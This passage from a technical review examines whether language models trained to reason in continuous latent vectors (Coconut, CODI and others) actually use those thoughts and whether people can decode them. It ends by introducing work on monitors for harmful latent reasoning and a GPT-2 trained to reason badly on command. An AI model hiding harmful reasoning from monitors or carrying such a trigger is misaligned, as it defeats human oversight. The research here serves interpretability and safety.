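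QwQ-32B's blends had an average entropy of only 0.18, lower than that of a 95-to-5 split between two words, so the researchers repeated the test with equal weights on the 3, 10 or 15 most likely words. By the middle layers, the hidden states had still moved close to those for the single most likely word.

To find out where this tendency comes from, they gave Pythia-1B, a small open model, equal blends of randomly chosen words. Its predictions became sharply concentrated in the last layers. A copy with random weights did not show this effect, and the effect grew gradually across versions saved during pretraining. Learning to predict one next word at a time therefore seems to teach a model to settle on one word.

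Even a model that preserved its blends might gain little from them. When QwQ-32B's soft tokens made a difference, the competing tokens were often punctuation or prepositions. *The Illusion of Superposition* suggests that useful parallel reasoning would have to combine whole strategies rather than alternative next words.

### Coconut with and without pretraining

A model trained to use continuous thoughts could learn superposition for itself. The same researchers trained Coconut on ProsQA, starting from GPT-2 and from three SmolLM2 models with up to 1.7 billion parameters. They also trained small networks from scratch on a simplified ProsQA with a 40-token vocabulary. The table shows accuracy in percent.

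| Model | With continuous thoughts | Thoughts removed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, pretrained | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| SmolLM2-135M, pretrained | 93.3 | 92.3 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B, pretrained | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| 2 layers, from scratch | 94.5 | 13.8 |
| 4 layers, from scratch | 96.2 | 16.0 |
| 8 layers, from scratch | 95.2 | 53.0 |
| 12 layers, from scratch | 91.2 | 34.1 |

The pretrained models barely needed their continuous thoughts to reach the answer. When the researchers decoded the hidden states of Coconut's GPT-2 with its output layer, the final answer was the strongest candidate from the start. In a GPT-2 trained on written reasoning, the strongest candidate was the correct next step, and the answer replaced it only at the end. Coconut's GPT-2 seems to have computed the answer while processing the question, then copied it from one thought to the next.

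In a two-layer network trained from scratch, the thoughts changed from step to step. The correct next point was usually the strongest candidate, but neighbouring points on wrong branches kept a substantial share. The pattern persisted even when the network had first learned to write the steps out.

The fall to 13.8 percent probably overstates how much the search mattered. Guessing between the two destinations would give 50 percent, so without its thoughts the network must often have named neither. Part of the drop may come from an input format it was never trained on. For the pretrained models, the researchers compared only the probabilities of the two possible answers, which avoids this problem.

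Width also made a large difference. The researchers built networks with about 15 million parameters each, making some wider and others deeper. With two layers and vectors of 768 numbers, accuracy averaged 96.0 percent with thoughts and 30.9 percent without. With 12 layers and vectors of 320 numbers, it averaged 72.4 percent with thoughts and 70.0 percent without. When they cut the vectors to 64 numbers or fewer, no network scored above 68.3 percent, however many layers it had.

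This is consistent with the theorem, whose hand-built network stores three copies of the token space in each vector and so requires at least 120 numbers for 40 tokens. A trained network could pack them more tightly, but 64 numbers leave little space. Width can't be the whole explanation, though, because the 12-layer network had vectors of 320 numbers, well above 120, and still made little use of its thoughts.

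Pretrained models may also keep alternatives that their output doesn't show. In *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested Coconut and CODI on yes-or-no questions from StrategyQA, choosing ones that the same model sometimes answered yes and sometimes no. One answer was far ahead from early on when they scored the two directly after each thought. But when they placed the hidden state in a separate prompt and measured the probabilities there, both answers remained fairly probable until the last step.

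Removing the thoughts or scoring the answers directly could therefore miss some of what the vectors contain. But support for both yes and no can be simple indecision, so it doesn't show that the model is working through an argument for each.

*Rationale Distribution Distillation via Flow Matching for Distributional Continuous Latent Reasoning* (2026) cites controlled experiments in which Coconut and CODI gained nothing from training on additional valid written solutions to the same questions. One might expect the extra solutions to help if the models' thoughts could hold more than one.

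### Do the theory and the experiments conflict?

The theorem is about what a transformer can do with the right weights, and the small networks trained from scratch show that training can find something similar. Neither result implies that a pretrained model will do the same, or that it can use a blend it has never trained on. The negative findings about soft tokens and fine-tuned models therefore don't contradict the theorem.

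The later tests contradict the original account of Coconut on GPT-2. Hao and colleagues made the model write its next step and saw several options in the first thought. The later researchers decoded the model's hidden states directly and found the final answer already dominant. Both observations may be accurate, because a model that already favours an answer could still give similar probabilities to several first steps. But the later tests make breadth-first search a poor explanation for GPT-2's high score.

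The models that show superposition differ from those that don't in more than pretraining. The networks trained from scratch also had a tiny vocabulary with one token per point, and their curriculum trained them to produce one point at a time, never a whole written solution. The Pythia result suggests that pretraining matters, but no experiment here separates its effect from the effects of these other differences.

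Depth may also explain the difference. A two-layer network can't follow a four-step path in one pass, so it has to keep track of several possible paths between passes. GPT-2 has 12 layers and can apparently solve the whole problem while reading it, so it doesn't need the thoughts. In repeated runs from scratch, removing the thoughts lowered scores by an average of about 65 points with two layers and by much less with eight or twelve. This suggests that models learn superposition when the task is too long for a single pass and training guides each step.

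Graph search is also unusually well suited to superposition. Following the links from B and C together gives the same result as following them separately and adding. Most calculations don't work this way. For example, squaring 3 and 4 separately and adding gives 25, but squaring their sum gives 49. A network could still keep the two numbers apart and look up each square, much as the hand-built network looks up links, but it would have to learn to do so for every operation it uses. When Aswal and colleagues looked for several intermediate results in the same thought on arithmetic problems, they found few in any of their models.

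## Do the answers depend on the continuous thoughts?

Coconut's GPT-2 scores about as well on ProsQA without its continuous thoughts as with them, so a high score doesn't show that the model uses them to reason. A model could answer correctly without them in at least two ways. Its layers may have learned to do the deleted reasoning steps while it reads the question, as iCoT trains a model to do. Or it may have learned a shortcut, relying on a feature of the question that usually accompanies the right answer but doesn't make it right.

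Jin, Yang and Wang (2026), in *Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough*, looked for shortcuts by editing ProsQA questions. They changed one link in each network so that the other possible answer became correct, and checked the new answers with a search program. A GPT-2 trained on written reasoning switched to the new answer on 72.5 percent of the questions it had originally got right. The rate was 16.6 percent for Coconut, 3.8 percent for CODI and 0.3 percent for a model trained only on answers. Editing alone did little harm, since accuracy was 96.8 percent when an edit left the correct answer unchanged.

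The Coconut model got worse at this during training, though its reasoning would have seemed to improve if judged by accuracy alone. Over ten passes through the data, its accuracy on the original questions rose from 72.8 to 90.6 percent, while its rate of switching fell from 69.5 to 28.3 percent.

Editing the question doesn't show where the model works out its answer, though. The model could use its continuous thoughts to take a shortcut, or it could reason soundly without them. To find out what the thoughts contribute, researchers have to change them directly.

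### What changing the thoughts can show

The simplest test is to remove the continuous thoughts. If accuracy holds, the model can answer without them, but it may still use them when they are present, because a network can compute the same answer in more than one way. If accuracy falls, the cause may be the missing content, the loss of extra positions to compute in, or an input format the model never saw in training.

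Replacing the thoughts with noise keeps their positions but destroys their content. If the answers stay the same, the exact content wasn't necessary, but if they change, the noise may just have disrupted the model. Cui, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?*, used noise about a hundred times as long as the vectors it disturbed. When they applied it to the last token of a written chain, a Llama model's accuracy on ProsQA fell from 90.6 to 0.4 percent. Guessing would score about 50 percent, so the noise must have damaged the model's ability to answer at all.

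Thoughts from another problem are a fairer replacement, because they resemble the vectors the model normally processes. In the lawn problem, three cuts at $100 cost $300. A researcher could insert the thoughts from a version where each cut costs $90. If the model then answered $270, the thoughts would carry information that determines the answer. An answer of $300 would mean that the model had relied on the question, and an answer that matched neither version, such as $512, would be hard to interpret.

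Researchers can also block later positions from attending to the thoughts, which leaves the input length unchanged. They can do this one layer at a time, as Tarasov and colleagues did with crammed vectors. If the answer changes, the later positions were using something in the thoughts, though it might be a signal that is the same for every problem. Measuring attention alone gives much weaker evidence. Aswal and colleagues forced thought positions on a GPT-2 that had no latent training, and it still directed substantial attention at them.

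### Patterns that also appear in the controls

In *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, Aswal and colleagues examined two patterns that earlier researchers had taken as signs of reasoning. Coconut appears to perform a breadth-first search on ProsQA, and CODI's thoughts often decode to intermediate results of a calculation, as if the model were using them as a scratchpad.

They trained GPT-2 with both methods and added controls. One control followed Coconut's curriculum but used learned placeholder tokens instead of feeding back hidden states. Another, a mixed-stage Coconut, kept the feedback but drew 30 percent of its training from other stages of the curriculum. They also tested an untrained GPT-2 and one trained on written reasoning.

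Neither pattern was specific to the mechanism it was supposed to reveal. The placeholder model reproduced the search pattern without any feedback. The mixed-stage model, which had the feedback, showed the reverse pattern, in which the probability of the candidate categories started high and fell with depth. On arithmetic, the placeholder model's hidden states decoded to correct intermediate results more often than CODI's did. In every model, the match between the order of the thoughts and the order of the written steps dropped sharply after the first steps, which would not happen with an orderly scratchpad.

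The researchers then removed the thoughts. The table shows percent accuracy with and without them, including a repeat of the arithmetic test on a one-billion-parameter Llama model.

| Model | GPT-2, ProsQA: with / without | GPT-2, GSM8K: with / without | Llama, GSM8K: with / without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placeholder tokens | 95.4 / 95.6 | 26.4 / 21.4 | 26.8 / 3.9 |
| Coconut | 98.0 / 97.8 | 35.7 / 7.7 | 33.2 / 12.1 |
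| Mixed-stage Coconut | 96.0 / 91.8 | 30.8 / 39.1 | 51.7 / 49.4 |
| CODI | 80.0 / 80.0 | 41.8 / 25.6 | 44.6 / 23.5 |

Removing the placeholders lowered Llama's accuracy by 23 points, even though placeholders carry nothing forward from one step to the next. The drops in the arithmetic columns therefore don't show that the answers depended on the content fed back through the continuous thoughts.

The mixed-stage GPT-2 improved without its thoughts, perhaps because it went back to writing out the steps. Cui and colleagues mixed the stages in a similar way, and their model wrote out the remaining steps when given fewer thoughts. The score of 39.1 percent is also close to the 41.9 percent GPT-2 gets with written reasoning.

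Activation patching gave stronger evidence. The researchers copied hidden states from one question into a run on another question with a different answer, and measured how far the model's predictions moved towards the first question's answer. On ProsQA, copying the thoughts had no effect, while copying the hidden states at the question's words had a large one. On arithmetic, copying all the thoughts together moved GPT-2's predictions further than copying anything else, for Coconut, mixed-stage Coconut and CODI. So GPT-2's thoughts on arithmetic do carry information about the particular problem, and that information affects the answer. On Llama, the result held for CODI, but copying Coconut's thoughts had almost no effect.

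Aswal and colleagues also searched each thought for the directions to which the answer was most sensitive. On arithmetic, deleting those directions lowered accuracy, while deleting the same number of random directions did not. On ProsQA, deleting them made no difference, but amplifying them up to a hundredfold changed more answers than amplifying random ones. They conclude that a model's use of its thoughts is a matter of degree. The arithmetic result supports this, but the ProsQA result is weaker evidence, because amplifying a direction a hundredfold can change an answer even if the model normally ignores that direction.

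### The shortcut tests in "Do Latent Tokens Think?"

Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025) are more critical in *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, calling Coconut's thoughts uninterpretable placeholders. They trained four chat models with seven to eight billion parameters on ProntoQA, using either written reasoning or five continuous thoughts. They then gave the models MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on many school and university subjects, and swapped the reasoning between questions.

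Replacing Llama 3 8B's written reasoning with another question's lowered its accuracy from 62.8 to 43.4 percent. Replacing its continuous thoughts the same way left accuracy almost unchanged, going from 60.9 to 61.0 percent. Across the four models, swapping the text changed 53 to 75 percent of the answers, while swapping the thoughts changed 8 to 23 percent. But these models had learned to use continuous thoughts only on logic puzzles about invented creatures, so their training did little to encourage thoughts that would help with a history or chemistry question.

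In the shortcut tests, the team trained Llama 3 8B with Coconut on data that contained a misleading cue. In one version, option C was the correct answer to about 75 percent of the MMLU training questions, while the correct answers to the test questions were spread evenly across the options. About 70 percent of the model's wrong answers were C, compared with about 30 percent after training on balanced data.

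The other version used HotpotQA. GPT-4o wrote a passage for each training question that was full of material related to the correct answer but never stated it. The model trained with these passages scored nearly 100 percent when test questions came with such a passage, 13 percent when they came without one, and almost zero when the passage pointed to a wrong answer. A model trained without the passages scored a little over 60 percent in all three cases.

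These results show that Coconut training doesn't protect a model from shortcuts, but not that continuous thoughts cause them, because Zhang and colleagues didn't run the same test on a model trained with written reasoning, which might have learned the same cues. They point out that errors caused by the misleading passages rose from 20 percent after the first pass through the data, when the reasoning was still written, to nearly 100 percent after the second, when continuous thoughts were introduced. But by then the model had also seen every misleading passage twice.

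### Latent reasoning about chess

All of these tests use models after supervised training. In *The Weight of Silence*, Kshirsagar (2026) ran the same tests before and after reinforcement learning, on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that chooses chess moves. The model first learned from 12,002 positions, each with a good move and a written explanation in five sections, on king safety, checks, captures, threats and improvements. A Coconut-style curriculum then replaced the sections one at a time with two continuous thoughts each. The share of legal moves was 46 percent with one section replaced, 48 percent with two and 19 percent with three, where Kshirsagar stopped the curriculum.

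The model in the main tests therefore has four thoughts in place of the sections on king safety and checks, and it still writes the other three sections. Reinforcement learning rewarded legal moves, and rewarded them more if the chess program Stockfish rated them higher. This raised the model's share of legal moves to 61 percent. A model that wrote out all its reasoning reached 52 percent with reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning also ended the first model's false claims of checkmate, which had appeared in 19 of 100 test positions. It didn't make the model better at finding the best move, and the model matched Stockfish's first choice 9 or 10 percent of the time at every stage.

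Kshirsagar then altered the four thoughts in several ways. The table gives the percentage of legal moves. The unaltered score after reinforcement learning is 58 here rather than 61 because of small numerical differences between runs.

| What fills the thought positions | Before, 100 positions | After, 100 positions | After, 1,000 positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own thoughts | 48 | 58 | 56.7 |
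| One average vector from other boards | 48 | 58 | 56.5 |
| Random vectors of normal length | 48 | 60 | 55.5 |
| Nothing (positions removed) | 44 | 57 | 54.7 |
| Padding tokens | 39 | 53 | 46.1 |
| Zeros | 1 | 9 | 11.3 |

The model found legal moves just as well when its continuous thoughts were replaced with an average vector or random noise, so this ability didn't depend on what the thoughts contained. Performance collapsed only when they were replaced with zeros, which never occur in normal use. The thoughts were also nearly the same for every board, with an average cosine similarity of 0.992 both before and after reinforcement learning. Vectors that similar still differ by about 13 percent of their length, which could hold some information about the board, but the substitution test shows that the model didn't need it to find a legal move.

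Kshirsagar concludes that reinforcement learning improved the weights and not the use of a scratchpad. Feed-forward networks accounted for 86 percent of the change in the weights, measured by its squared size. This is little evidence about the role of the thoughts, since the weights also produce them.

The thoughts might have lacked a training signal, so Kshirsagar tried a version in which the model sampled a token at each thought position, which let reinforcement learning adjust those choices too. Only 50 percent of this version's moves were legal. That may mean that better thoughts don't help, or that this way of training them works badly.

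The paper also argues that reinforcement learning made the model more robust, because with zeros the model kept 2 percent of its legal moves before the training and 16 percent after. But as an appendix acknowledges, zeros reduced the number of legal moves per 100 by about the same amount, 47 before and 49 after.

I would not expect the chess result to carry over to latent reasoning in general.

The continuous thoughts had hardly any content specific to the board, so the experiment shows that training failed to put such content there, not that the model ignored it. The model could also reason in the three sections it still wrote as text. All the results come from one training run per stage on one base model, and a lead of 61 to 52 percent on 100 positions could be due to chance.

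### Where the results differ

In other experiments, the thoughts matter more in some settings than in others. Cui and colleagues added their very strong noise to the latent reasoning of models trained with four methods. Coconut and CODI put few constraints on what the thoughts contain, while CoLaR trains each latent step to match an average of several written tokens. SIM-CoT, used here on top of CODI, trains each thought so that a decoder can recover the matching written step from it. The table gives accuracy in percent.

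| Method | GPT-2, ProsQA: clean / noise | Llama 1B, ProsQA: clean / noise | GPT-2, GSM8K: clean / noise | Llama 1B, GSM8K: clean / noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 97.8 / 89.0 | 99.4 / 99.4 | 34.1 / 3.8 | 37.0 / 20.6 |
| CODI | 80.8 / 80.8 | 100.0 / 99.6 | 43.6 / 8.9 | 55.6 / 27.5 |
| CoLaR | 77.5 / 46.8 | 98.2 / 60.9 | 18.4 / 2.8 | 25.2 / 3.3 |
| SIM-CoT | 80.6 / 75.6 | 100.0 / 97.6 | 42.2 / 7.1 | 56.0 / 10.1 |

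Adding noise to the continuous thoughts lowered accuracy far more on arithmetic than on logic, and the larger model kept more of its arithmetic score with Coconut and CODI. CoLaR depended on its latent steps for both tasks, but it was the least accurate on arithmetic. SIM-CoT was about as accurate as CODI, but with Llama its arithmetic score fell much further under noise than CODI's did. Closer supervision can apparently make a model depend more on its continuous thoughts, though SIM-CoT still barely needed them on ProsQA.

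Li and colleagues, in *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, set one thought at a time to zero in models with up to four billion parameters. This changed more answers to arithmetic questions than to everyday-knowledge questions, more with Coconut than with CODI, and fewer in stronger models. Dilgren and Wiegreffe found that models often don't need their latent tokens.

The form of the answer may explain part of the gap between logic and arithmetic. Jin and colleagues trained Coconut on two versions of the same GSM8K problems. As training went on, replacing the model's thoughts with noise changed fewer answers when it had to choose between two options, as in ProsQA, but more when it had to produce the number itself. Coconut beat written reasoning only on the two-choice version.

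Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) make the main case that larger models' answers depend on continuous thoughts, in *Demystifying Hidden-State Recurrence*. Their method, Switch, lets an eight-billion-parameter Qwen3 model enter and leave latent mode in the middle of a written solution. They tested the model on problems it had already solved using latent steps, so its starting accuracy was 100 percent. Accuracy fell to 33.3 percent when they replaced the latent vectors with zeros, to 90.5 percent when they used random vectors of normal length, and to 81.0 percent when they skipped the latent steps. They conclude that the latent steps perform important computation specific to each problem.

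Kshirsagar found almost the same order of damage in chess but drew the opposite conclusion. On the question of content, the Switch numbers fit Kshirsagar's reading better, because the model still solved nine problems in ten with a random vector, which contains nothing about the problem. The sample may be small, since all three scores are whole numbers out of 21. If there were only 21 problems, the model solved two fewer with noise and four fewer with skipping. Because the researchers selected problems the model had got right, any disturbance could only lower the score.

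### What would settle the question

A convincing test would use problems too long for the model to solve in a single pass, require an open-ended answer, and allow no written reasoning that could produce the answer instead. It would then replace the model's continuous thoughts with those from a problem that differs in one detail, like the $90 lawn. If the answer depends on the thoughts, it should change to the one the inserted thoughts imply. Changing an early thought should also change the later ones in the way the calculation requires.

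The same swap should fail in a control model trained on the same curriculum with placeholder tokens. Otherwise, the effect might come from the extra positions rather than from feeding hidden states back. The result should also hold across several training runs. *The Illusion of Superposition* used only one run for its Coconut experiments on GPT-2.

Researchers have run parts of this test. Jin and colleagues swapped thoughts between original and edited ProsQA questions, and the answers rarely changed. On arithmetic, Aswal and colleagues' patching results come closest to a positive demonstration, but they measured how far the predictions moved and didn't check whether each thought led to the next like steps in a calculation. Those models had at most about a billion parameters and six thoughts.

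## Can people read a continuous thought?

In arithmetic problems, some continuous thoughts carry information about the problem that affects the answer. Patching alone doesn't reveal what that information is. To read a thought, a person has to translate a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers into something like "3 + 5 = 8", then check that the model uses the vector that way. Researchers have done both for short arithmetic problems.

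### Decoding one arithmetic problem

Cywinski, Bussmann and colleagues give the clearest worked example in *Can we interpret latent reasoning using current mechanistic interpretability tools?*, a forum post from December 2025. They studied a one-billion-parameter Llama model trained through CODI's self-distillation to think in six latent steps. In one problem, a team starts with 3 members and recruits 5 more, and then each member recruits 2 more people. The solution takes three steps: 3 + 5 = 8, 8 × 2 = 16 and 8 + 16 = 24.

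The logit lens showed a high probability for 8 at the third latent vector and for 16 at the fifth. The final answer, 24, did not appear in the latent vectors, because CODI's training leaves out the last written step. Most of the other tokens had very low probabilities and no obvious meaning. The same pattern held across 1,000 problems, which the researchers made by filling 20 templates with numbers from 1 to 10. The two intermediate results had high probabilities even when the model's answer was wrong.

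A number decoded from a continuous thought may not affect the model's answer. Aswal and colleagues found correct intermediate results even in a control model that had no continuous thoughts. To test whether the vectors affect the answer, Cywinski's team replaced them one at a time. Accuracy didn't change when the replacement was an average of vectors from other problems with the same intermediate result. It fell when the average came from problems with different intermediate results, but only at the third and fifth vectors. Even random vectors did no harm in the last two of the other positions.

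The researchers then tested whether they could predict the new answer. If the fifth vector in the team problem comes from problems where the second result was 10, the model should add 8 and 10 and answer 18. The model gave the predicted answer far more often than it did without patching or with a random vector, but still in only a minority of cases, a rate the researchers describe as "not very high". They point out that they changed one vector while the question still implied the old answer.

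The researchers tested how much the latent vectors can do without the numbers in the question. They averaged the model's activations over 50 versions of each template, which kept the structure of the problem but blurred the values. The model then almost never answered correctly. Putting the original latent vectors back raised accuracy to about 20 percent, compared with 55 percent for the intact question. Average vectors from other problems with the same intermediate results worked equally well, so the vectors seem to contribute little beyond those results. The gap between 20 and 55 percent suggests that the model also works directly from the question.

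The researchers also checked how much latent reasoning helps by training one model to answer in three ways, using the same weights for all three. CODI's original comparison used a separate model trained only on answers, not on the written solutions. The table shows accuracy in percent. MultiArith and SVAMP are two more sets of arithmetic word problems, and CommonsenseQA tests everyday knowledge.

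| Test | Direct answer | Written reasoning | Latent reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 36.7 | 42.1 | 41.6 |
| MultiArith | 67.8 | 80.4 | 83.3 |
| SVAMP | 45.8 | 48.5 | 48.5 |
| CommonsenseQA | 67.2 | 64.8 | 66.9 |

Latent reasoning added about five points on GSM8K, far less than the 25 in the original comparison, so most of the original gain probably came from training on written solutions.

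### How many thoughts a model can skip

In *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) extended this work to Coconut as well as CODI, using GPT-2 and the one-billion-parameter Llama. They first measured how much of its reasoning each model needed. They inserted the closing marker after zero to five of the six thoughts and noted when the answer stopped changing. For models with written reasoning, they removed whole steps instead. The table shows the average percentage each model needed.

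| Model and test | Written reasoning | Coconut | CODI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, GSM8K | 99.3 | 69.0 | 53.6 |
| Llama 1B, GSM8K | 90.6 | 22.5 | 37.7 |
| GPT-2, ProsQA | 97.7 | 0.0 | 4.0 |
| Llama 1B, ProsQA | 74.7 | 0.0 | 0.7 |
| GPT-2, ProntoQA | 47.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Llama 1B, ProntoQA | 54.7 | 0.0 | 0.7 |

On the two logic tests, the models could skip nearly all of their thoughts. ProntoQA may not require logic. Dilgren and Wiegreffe noticed that a solver can get every problem right by always moving to the category with the most outgoing links, and it can find that category by counting how often each name appears in the question.

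They also repeated the comparison with models trained to answer in three ways. On the logic tests, latent reasoning scored within 0.4 points of answering directly. On GSM8K, it clearly helped only one of the four models, CODI on GPT-2, which rose from 27.8 to 33.7 percent. Coconut on Llama gained 0.9 points. CODI on Llama did 2.4 points worse with latent reasoning than without, although Cywinski's team had found a gain with nearly the same setup. Training a model to answer in three ways can weaken its latent reasoning. Coconut on GPT-2 scored 33.1 percent when trained only for latent reasoning and 22.1 percent when trained for all three.

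Dilgren and Wiegreffe then decoded only the arithmetic models trained solely for latent reasoning, because a thought the model can skip is weak evidence of how it reached its answer.

### Looking for the expected solution

The first decoding method starts from a known solution. For each latent vector, the logit lens gives the ten most likely tokens. A search program then works backwards from the answer, checking that the numbers needed for each step appear at earlier positions than that step's result. It ignores operators such as plus and minus signs, because the vectors rarely decode to them.

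In one problem, Carmen spends 10 minutes on each of 3 crosswords and 5 minutes on each of 8 sudoku puzzles. Coconut's first vector decoded to 3 and 10, among other tokens, and its second to 30. The third, however, decoded to an end-of-text marker and words such as "whereas" and "plus". The fourth decoded to 5 and 8, the fifth to 40, and the last to 70, the correct total.

For Coconut on GPT-2, the program found the standard solution behind 54 percent of correct answers. That rose to 65 percent when it also accepted other valid solutions, and to 93 percent when it could take starting numbers from the question instead of the vectors. The other three models reached 65 to 71 percent when the program could use the question's numbers, but only 8 to 17 percent when it couldn't. Their vectors mostly held the results of calculations, such as 30 and 40, rather than the numbers used to calculate them.

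With ten tokens at each position, a solution could match by chance, so Dilgren and Wiegreffe also searched the tokens for solutions to other problems with the same number of steps. They found one only 2 to 8 percent of the time, even when they tried five such solutions per problem.

Some of the failures came from the search itself. In a problem about crabs, the model added three numbers at once, and the list of valid solutions didn't include that route. In another problem, the solution wrote 30 percent as 30/100, while the vectors showed only "30". The true rate for these problems may therefore be higher than the measured rate. But the measured rate fell quickly as solutions got longer, from 99 percent with two steps to 38 percent with five for Coconut on GPT-2, and from 85 to 20 percent for CODI.

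Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, found a similar limit on a task that applies a formula repeatedly to its own output. With long chains, they could usually decode only the last intermediate value, and occasionally the last two, from CODI's thoughts. A transformer that writes out its steps can produce the whole sequence. CODI may have found a shortcut that never computes the missing values, rather than storing them in an unreadable form. Its accuracy dropped sharply on versions of the task where such shortcuts are harder to find.

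### Finding a solution without knowing it in advance

Dilgren and Wiegreffe's second method, forward chaining, doesn't start from an expected solution, so it can find solutions that a search for the expected one would miss. It assumes that the most likely whole number at each latent vector is the result of a step. It then lists every combination of earlier numbers that would give that result and tests each one by changing numbers in the question.

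In one problem, Ali has 22 medals and Izzy has 5 fewer. Together they have a tenth of all the medals given out, and the question asks how many were given out. At the third latent vector of CODI on Llama, the top number was 17. The program found two ways to get 17: 22 − 5 and 5 + 22 − 10.

| Change to the question | If the step is 22 − 5 | If the step is 5 + 22 − 10 | Number decoded |
|---|---|---|---|
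| 22 becomes 23 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| 5 becomes 6 | 16 | 18 | 16 |
| 10 becomes 20 | 17 | 7 | 17 |

Only 22 − 5 fits all three rows. The same procedure gave 22 + 17 = 39 at the fifth vector and 39 × 10 = 390 at the answer. The two intermediate results were at the third and fifth vectors, as in Cywinski's team problem.

Dilgren and Wiegreffe run three such checks on each step. They used 460 problems in which every number was different and fitted in one token. For Coconut on GPT-2, the method found a complete verified solution for 93 percent of correct answers when one check per step had to succeed, 84 percent when two did, and 67 percent when all three did. The rate for wrong answers was up to 62 percentage points lower.

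Dilgren and Wiegreffe suggest that the model skips steps on problems it gets wrong, which makes it more likely to miscalculate. The method also favours correct answers because it accepts only steps whose arithmetic is correct. If the model had added 22 and 17 and got 38, the method might find no valid step. Longer problems probably contribute too, since they are harder to decode and the model is more likely to get them wrong.

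People can sometimes find the cause of a wrong answer by reading the vectors. In one problem, Bailey receives $5 a week for 8 weeks and ends up with $100, and the model must find how much she had at first. Coconut answered 140. Its vectors contained the correct total allowance, 40, and the right answer, 60, was among the top ten tokens at the answer position. But 140 ranked higher, as if the model had added the allowance to the $100 instead of subtracting it. Across the four models, the search for known solutions found a correct one in the vectors for 24 to 36 percent of wrong answers.

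Forward chaining changes the question and not the vectors, so it shows that a vector responds to the question as a given step would, but not that later steps use the result. It also requires the possible operations to be few and the results to differ from one another, so it wouldn't work on logic problems where every step ends in "true" or "false".

### A stricter test and a built-in decoder

Ouali, Bulat and Tzimiropoulos (2026), in *What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching*, used a stricter test. They counted a model's reasoning on a question as readable only if every intermediate result appeared in the right order as the single most likely token, and they included questions the model got wrong. By this measure, the reasoning was readable on 19.1 percent of questions for Coconut and 38.5 percent for CODI.

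In the FLaRe method, one network learns to compress written equations into eight vectors, and a second, the decoder, learns to turn those vectors back into text. For each question, the reasoning model then refines random noise into eight vectors over several passes. The decoder could recover all the intermediate results in order from these vectors for 48.6 percent of questions.

A purpose-built decoder can also make a thought look better than it is. Ouali and colleagues note that the decoder can turn an imprecise vector into well-formed equations. On GSM8K, the decoded text gave the right answer 62.6 percent of the time, and the model itself 59.1 percent. In some cases, a person would therefore read a correct solution even though the model's own answer was wrong.

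The researchers also ran a swap test. They changed one number in each question, replaced the original question's thoughts with those from the changed question, and checked whether the answer changed to match. With written reasoning, it changed to match in 97.2 percent of pairs. The rate was 7.3 percent for Coconut, 31.8 percent for CODI and 37.3 percent for the finished FLaRe model. Part of the shortfall comes from thoughts that were already wrong before the swap. When the researchers kept only pairs where FLaRe had answered both questions correctly, its rate rose to 76 percent.

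### Probing and editing thoughts in larger models

In *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026) used three kinds of probe on models with three to eight billion parameters, trained with Coconut or CODI. They conclude that the vectors are compressed but faithful versions of written reasoning steps.

The structural probes compare latent vectors with the hidden states at the end of each written step. One metric, centred kernel alignment, measures whether problems that lie close together in one set of vectors also lie close together in the other. Chang's team reports strong alignment. They also trained a linear map to turn latent vectors into the matching hidden states, which raised the cosine similarity by 0.61 over the unchanged vectors. When they applied the output layer directly, the top token matched the written step 38 percent of the time.

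These results show that the two kinds of vector have related content, but two vectors may match partly because they come from the same problem. Two vectors about Carmen's puzzles could be similar without both encoding 10 × 3 = 30.

The causal probes change the vectors and record how often the answer changes.

| Change | Answers that changed, percent |
|---|---|
| Remove all latent vectors | 10.7 |
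| Keep only the first | 8.7 |
| Rotate an early vector towards one that supports the answer | 21.5 |
| Move an early vector to make the correct answer more likely | 24.1 |
| Insert all latent vectors from another problem | 2.5 |
| Insert written reasoning from another problem | 95.0 |

Chang and colleagues call the early vectors "causal hubs" because small edits to them can change the answer. I think the table shows only that an early vector can push the model towards an answer, not that the model normally relies on it. The edits changed more answers than removing the vectors did. Removing every vector changed only about one answer in nine, and keeping the first lowered that by just two percentage points. The last two rows also fit poorly with the claim that the vectors hold a reusable plan.

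The geometric probes measure the shape of the path from one vector to the next. The team trained a small network to assign each vector a score, called its energy, that should fall at every step from the question to the answer. It fell at every step in 99 percent of cases, which they take as a sign of orderly progress towards a solution. But because the network was trained to produce falling scores, it could do so just by recognising each vector's position in the sequence, even if the vectors were getting no closer to the answer.

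They then turned each finding into a way of editing the vectors while the model runs, with no further training. The edit based on early vectors works on the second one. The program finds the most similar training problem, takes its last latent vector, t, and rotates the model's second vector, z₂, part of the way towards it:

new z₂ = ‖z₂‖ × slerp(z₂/‖z₂‖, t/‖t‖; α)

Here slerp rotates one direction toward another along the shortest arc, and α is the fraction of the arc covered, which the team set to 0.1. Multiplying by ‖z₂‖ keeps the vector's original length. An alternative moves z₂ in the direction that most increases the probability of the correct answer. As described, that version requires the answer in advance, which limits its practical use.

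The rotation raised Coconut's accuracy on GSM8K with Qwen3-8B from 50.4 to 51.6 percent, and the alternative raised it to 52.2 percent. Adjusting the vectors with the linear map gave 51.9 percent, and the two geometric edits gave 51.0 and 51.4 percent. Across all the models and tests, including everyday-knowledge questions, every edit raised accuracy by 0.4 to 1.8 points.

The consistency is encouraging, but the largest gain is only about 24 more correct answers out of GSM8K's 1,319 test questions. For the Qwen model, the scores in the paper's tuning table are identical to its reported test scores, so the team may have chosen the settings using the test questions. They kept those settings for the other models, which showed similar gains. The main comparison also lacks random edits of the same size, so it is hard to know whether the gains come from understanding the vectors or from disturbing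 them slightly.

### Detecting harmful reasoning

For safety, it might be enough for a monitor to tell whether a thought belongs to a harmful kind of reasoning, without translating it into words. Ramjee tested this in *Ulterior Motives* by training a GPT-2 model to reason badly on command.

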